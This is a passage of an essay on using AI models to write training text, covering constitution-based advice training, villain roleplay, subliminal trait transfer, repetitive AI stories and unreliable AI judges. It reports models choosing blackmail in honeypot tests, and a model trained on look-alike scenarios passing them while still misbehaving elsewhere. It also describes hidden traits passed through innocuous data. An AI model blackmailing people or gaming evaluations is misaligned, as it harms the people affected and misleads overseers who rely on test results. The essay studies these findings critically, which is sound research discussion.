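But the model could recognise the better answer even before the training. Models that chose blackmail often saw the objection to it. One called the plan "an ethical gray area", noted that it could count as blackmail, and went ahead because the stakes were high. After the training, a model in the same position considered five options and rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic principles. The training seems to have led the model to act on what it already knew, much as Conan Doyle gave Holmes maxims that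 he himself knew but neglected. This also fits the tests of expert personas, in which playing a role rarely gave a model knowledge it lacked.

The constitution gave the model a standard that it didn't have to invent. Kutasov and colleagues removed the whole final rewrite, so the experiment can't separate the gain from rereading from the gain from having the constitution at hand. A test in which the model did the final rewrite without seeing the constitution could. If the rewritten advice still worked, more of the improvement would have come from the model itself.

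A model can also pass a test without becoming much better. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In very different situations, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train that way. Training on the advice conversations seems less prone to this problem, because the model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment of its conduct.

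### Better at saints than at villains

Lewis thought authors found villains easy to write because they had only to release passions they normally restrain, but language models play villains less well than good characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. The levels ranged from moral paragons such as Jean Valjean to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel boy king of *Game of Thrones*. Other models then deducted points for words and actions that were out of character. The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

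Most of the drop in the models' scores comes when characters become selfish, before they become malicious. The models lost the most points on hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen tries to get into the tower of a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 had them insult and shove each other. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that was the best at villains, wrote a contest of hints and calculated smiles.

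Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the models' weaker portrayal of villains. A human author who never lies to friends can still enjoy writing a liar, whereas post-training seems to restrain deceit in both the Assistant and the characters it plays. This explanation is plausible, but the effect is small. Each point of deduction takes half a point off the score, so if the dialogues are equally long, the gap between paragons and villains amounts to roughly one extra minor slip per character. The results also don't show that models play saints well, only that they play them better than villains, and the researchers didn't compare the models with human writers.

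An AI's weakness at writing manipulators could still make its good characters worse. Dostoevsky gave Ivan the strongest case he could, and Zosima is more impressive because his views appear alongside it. An author whose manipulators start shouting will give a sage easy opponents. A model trained on such stories might learn to resist bullies but not someone who is charming, patient and dishonest.

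### Traits that aren't on the page

An AI author may also pass on traits that no reader could find in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when they ask for its favourite animal.

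*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that preferences could also pass from a teacher model to a student model through solutions to maths problems and computer code. The student often picked up a related trait. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase its student's likelihood of naming green by a larger factor than its likelihood of naming emerald. In three-quarters of 900 cases, the likelihood of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's favourite.

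If faults of character can spread this way, even a story with no visible faults might carry one. An editor could object to Dostoevsky's prejudice because it is visible in what Alyosha says, but nobody could find a fondness for cats in a list of numbers. The experiments by Zhao and Zhong used teachers and students that began as the same model, and a company that has its model write training text for the next version may come close to that arrangement.

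The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues tested Qwen, a Chinese model that named the wolf in about 9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, it did so in up to 50%, but only when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training. Without that instruction, the rate was about 13%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on (LoRA). They couldn't check the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because the company doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them.

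Good traits might be passed on the same way. Kutasov and colleagues told a model to be honest and open, collected its replies and then deleted the instruction, much as other researchers did with a model they told to love cats. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from patterns in the replies that nobody can see. The visible reasoning is a simpler explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out hidden patterns.

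### Elias the lighthouse keeper

Models tend to write similar stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a total of 20,000 stories without specifying a topic. At least one of the same eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character named Elias, a name about 900 times as common there as in a sample of recent novels. The cause isn't clear. Only about 4% of the stories in one model's post-training data contained any of the eleven words.

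Models tend to give stock answers to bare requests, and more specific requests don't solve the problem. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, gave ten models prompts that amateur writers had used on Reddit. They then used an automatic method, which agreed with human judges 82% of the time, to decide which of two stories was closer to a third. When the third story and one of the two came from the same model, that one was usually rated closer 80–90% of the time. A person's story was rated closer to another person's than to a model's only 31% of the time. Showing the models earlier stories and asking for something as different as possible did little to help.

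AI writers' repeated morals might do harm, although their repeated names don't. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had GPT-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. In the stories for nearly every country, someone who lives in or returns to a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that popular Chinese models use a different formula, in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. Neither plot leaves much room for a wise character who tells the town that its tradition is cruel. In 1785, an author who habitually wrote the first plot would have been unlikely to give any character Bentham's argument.

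*Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research finding that AI stories also tend to explain their themes too much and follow a single tidy plot. The excess explanation may matter less for training than for literature, since the advice conversations worked best when they spelled out their reasons. But a narrator who explains every lesson can pass on only the lessons it can put into words.

Better instructions and better examples to copy both help AI writers. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that adding an individual author's biography to each prompt reduced the average similarity between AI texts from 0.68 to 0.58, on a scale where 1 means identical. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had three models and 28 trained writers imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human imitations 82.7% of the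 time when the models were given only prompts. After the researchers trained the models on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI imitations 62% of the time. Like Dostoevsky with the sermons of Tikhon, the models wrote better than usual once they had a good source. But the experts were judging prose, and an author can copy a sage's style without acquiring the sage's judgment.

### AI judges of AI writing

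A developer who has a model generate a million documents can't read them all, so another model usually picks the good ones. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested such a judge on 100 stories by people and 100 by five models. Neither the judge nor the human readers knew who had written each story. The readers rated the two groups similarly, with average creativity scores of 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. The AI judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities, and gave every AI story full marks on six of them, including creativity and originality.

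A judge that gives every candidate full marks can't identify the best one. This judge was little better on the human stories, where its scores for surprise barely correlated with the readers' scores (0.01). An author who relied on it would have no reason to revise anything, though a more discerning judge might do better.

Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, found that OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 gave near-gibberish high marks for literary quality, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He began with a plain description of a man walking past a surveillance camera in the rain and made it steadily more absurd, adding phrases such as "Photons whispering prayers". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' rating of it. Other researchers have yet to review the work, and the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin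 doubted that people are very different from the models in this respect. But people have an advantage over copies of a single model, because those who fall for different kinds of nonsense can correct one another.

Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected honeypot replies with the preference model, the program that scores replies in ordinary post-training, than with a judge that checked only whether the AI had taken the bait. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor idea of how to behave in such situations. If they're right, the preference model couldn't correct the author's fault because it had the same one.

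The final rewrite also relied on a copy of the author. It worked, probably because the copy had a written standard to refer to and because the researchers measured what the trained model did, rather than asking a model whether the advice was wise. It is fairly easy to tell whether an AI has sent a blackmail email. If the researchers had been trying to improve the answers to Ivan's question about the suffering of children, they would have had no such measurement and would have relied almost entirely on the copy's approval.

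### What a machine author is good for

The clearest advantage of AI authors is their price. Hamilton and Mimno paid $180 for 12.8 million words, or about $14 per million. At that rate, a text as long as *The Brothers Karamazov* would cost around $5. They used small, cheap models, but even at a hundred times the price, a developer could order variations that no novelist would have the patience to write. AI authors may also be more consistent. Dostoevsky gave Zosima a charity that he failed to show in his own letter from a spa, while a model given the constitution for every draft can apply the same principle to thousands of situations without fatigue or inconsistency.

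Their range is harder to judge. A model can imitate a podcast, a legal opinion or a sermon, and few human authors could do all three. But copies of a model don't differ from one another as human authors do. The book of Proverbs collects the best moments of many people, whereas Claude wrote the largest collection of constitutional documents that Kutasov and colleagues describe, which has over 300 million tokens. To stop Claude repeating itself, they banned common names such as Chen, Sarah and Emily. That is a sensible precaution, but researchers can't make a similar list of moral assumptions they haven't noticed.

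Consistency is also a weakness when the author is wrong, because copies of one model tend to miss the same mistakes. Mixing models from different companies should help somewhat, but different models may not be very independent of one another. When D K and Hatzel compared an AI story with one by a person and one by a model, the person's story was the closer match at most 17% of the time.

Human readers are the obvious remedy, but their judgments depend on their expertise. The lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment consistently preferred AI writing, including the versions that experts rejected. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that trained writers agreed moderately about the quality of writing, while general readers hardly agreed at all. Expert readers are also slow. At 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need more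 than three months to read the stories that Hamilton and Mimno bought for $180.
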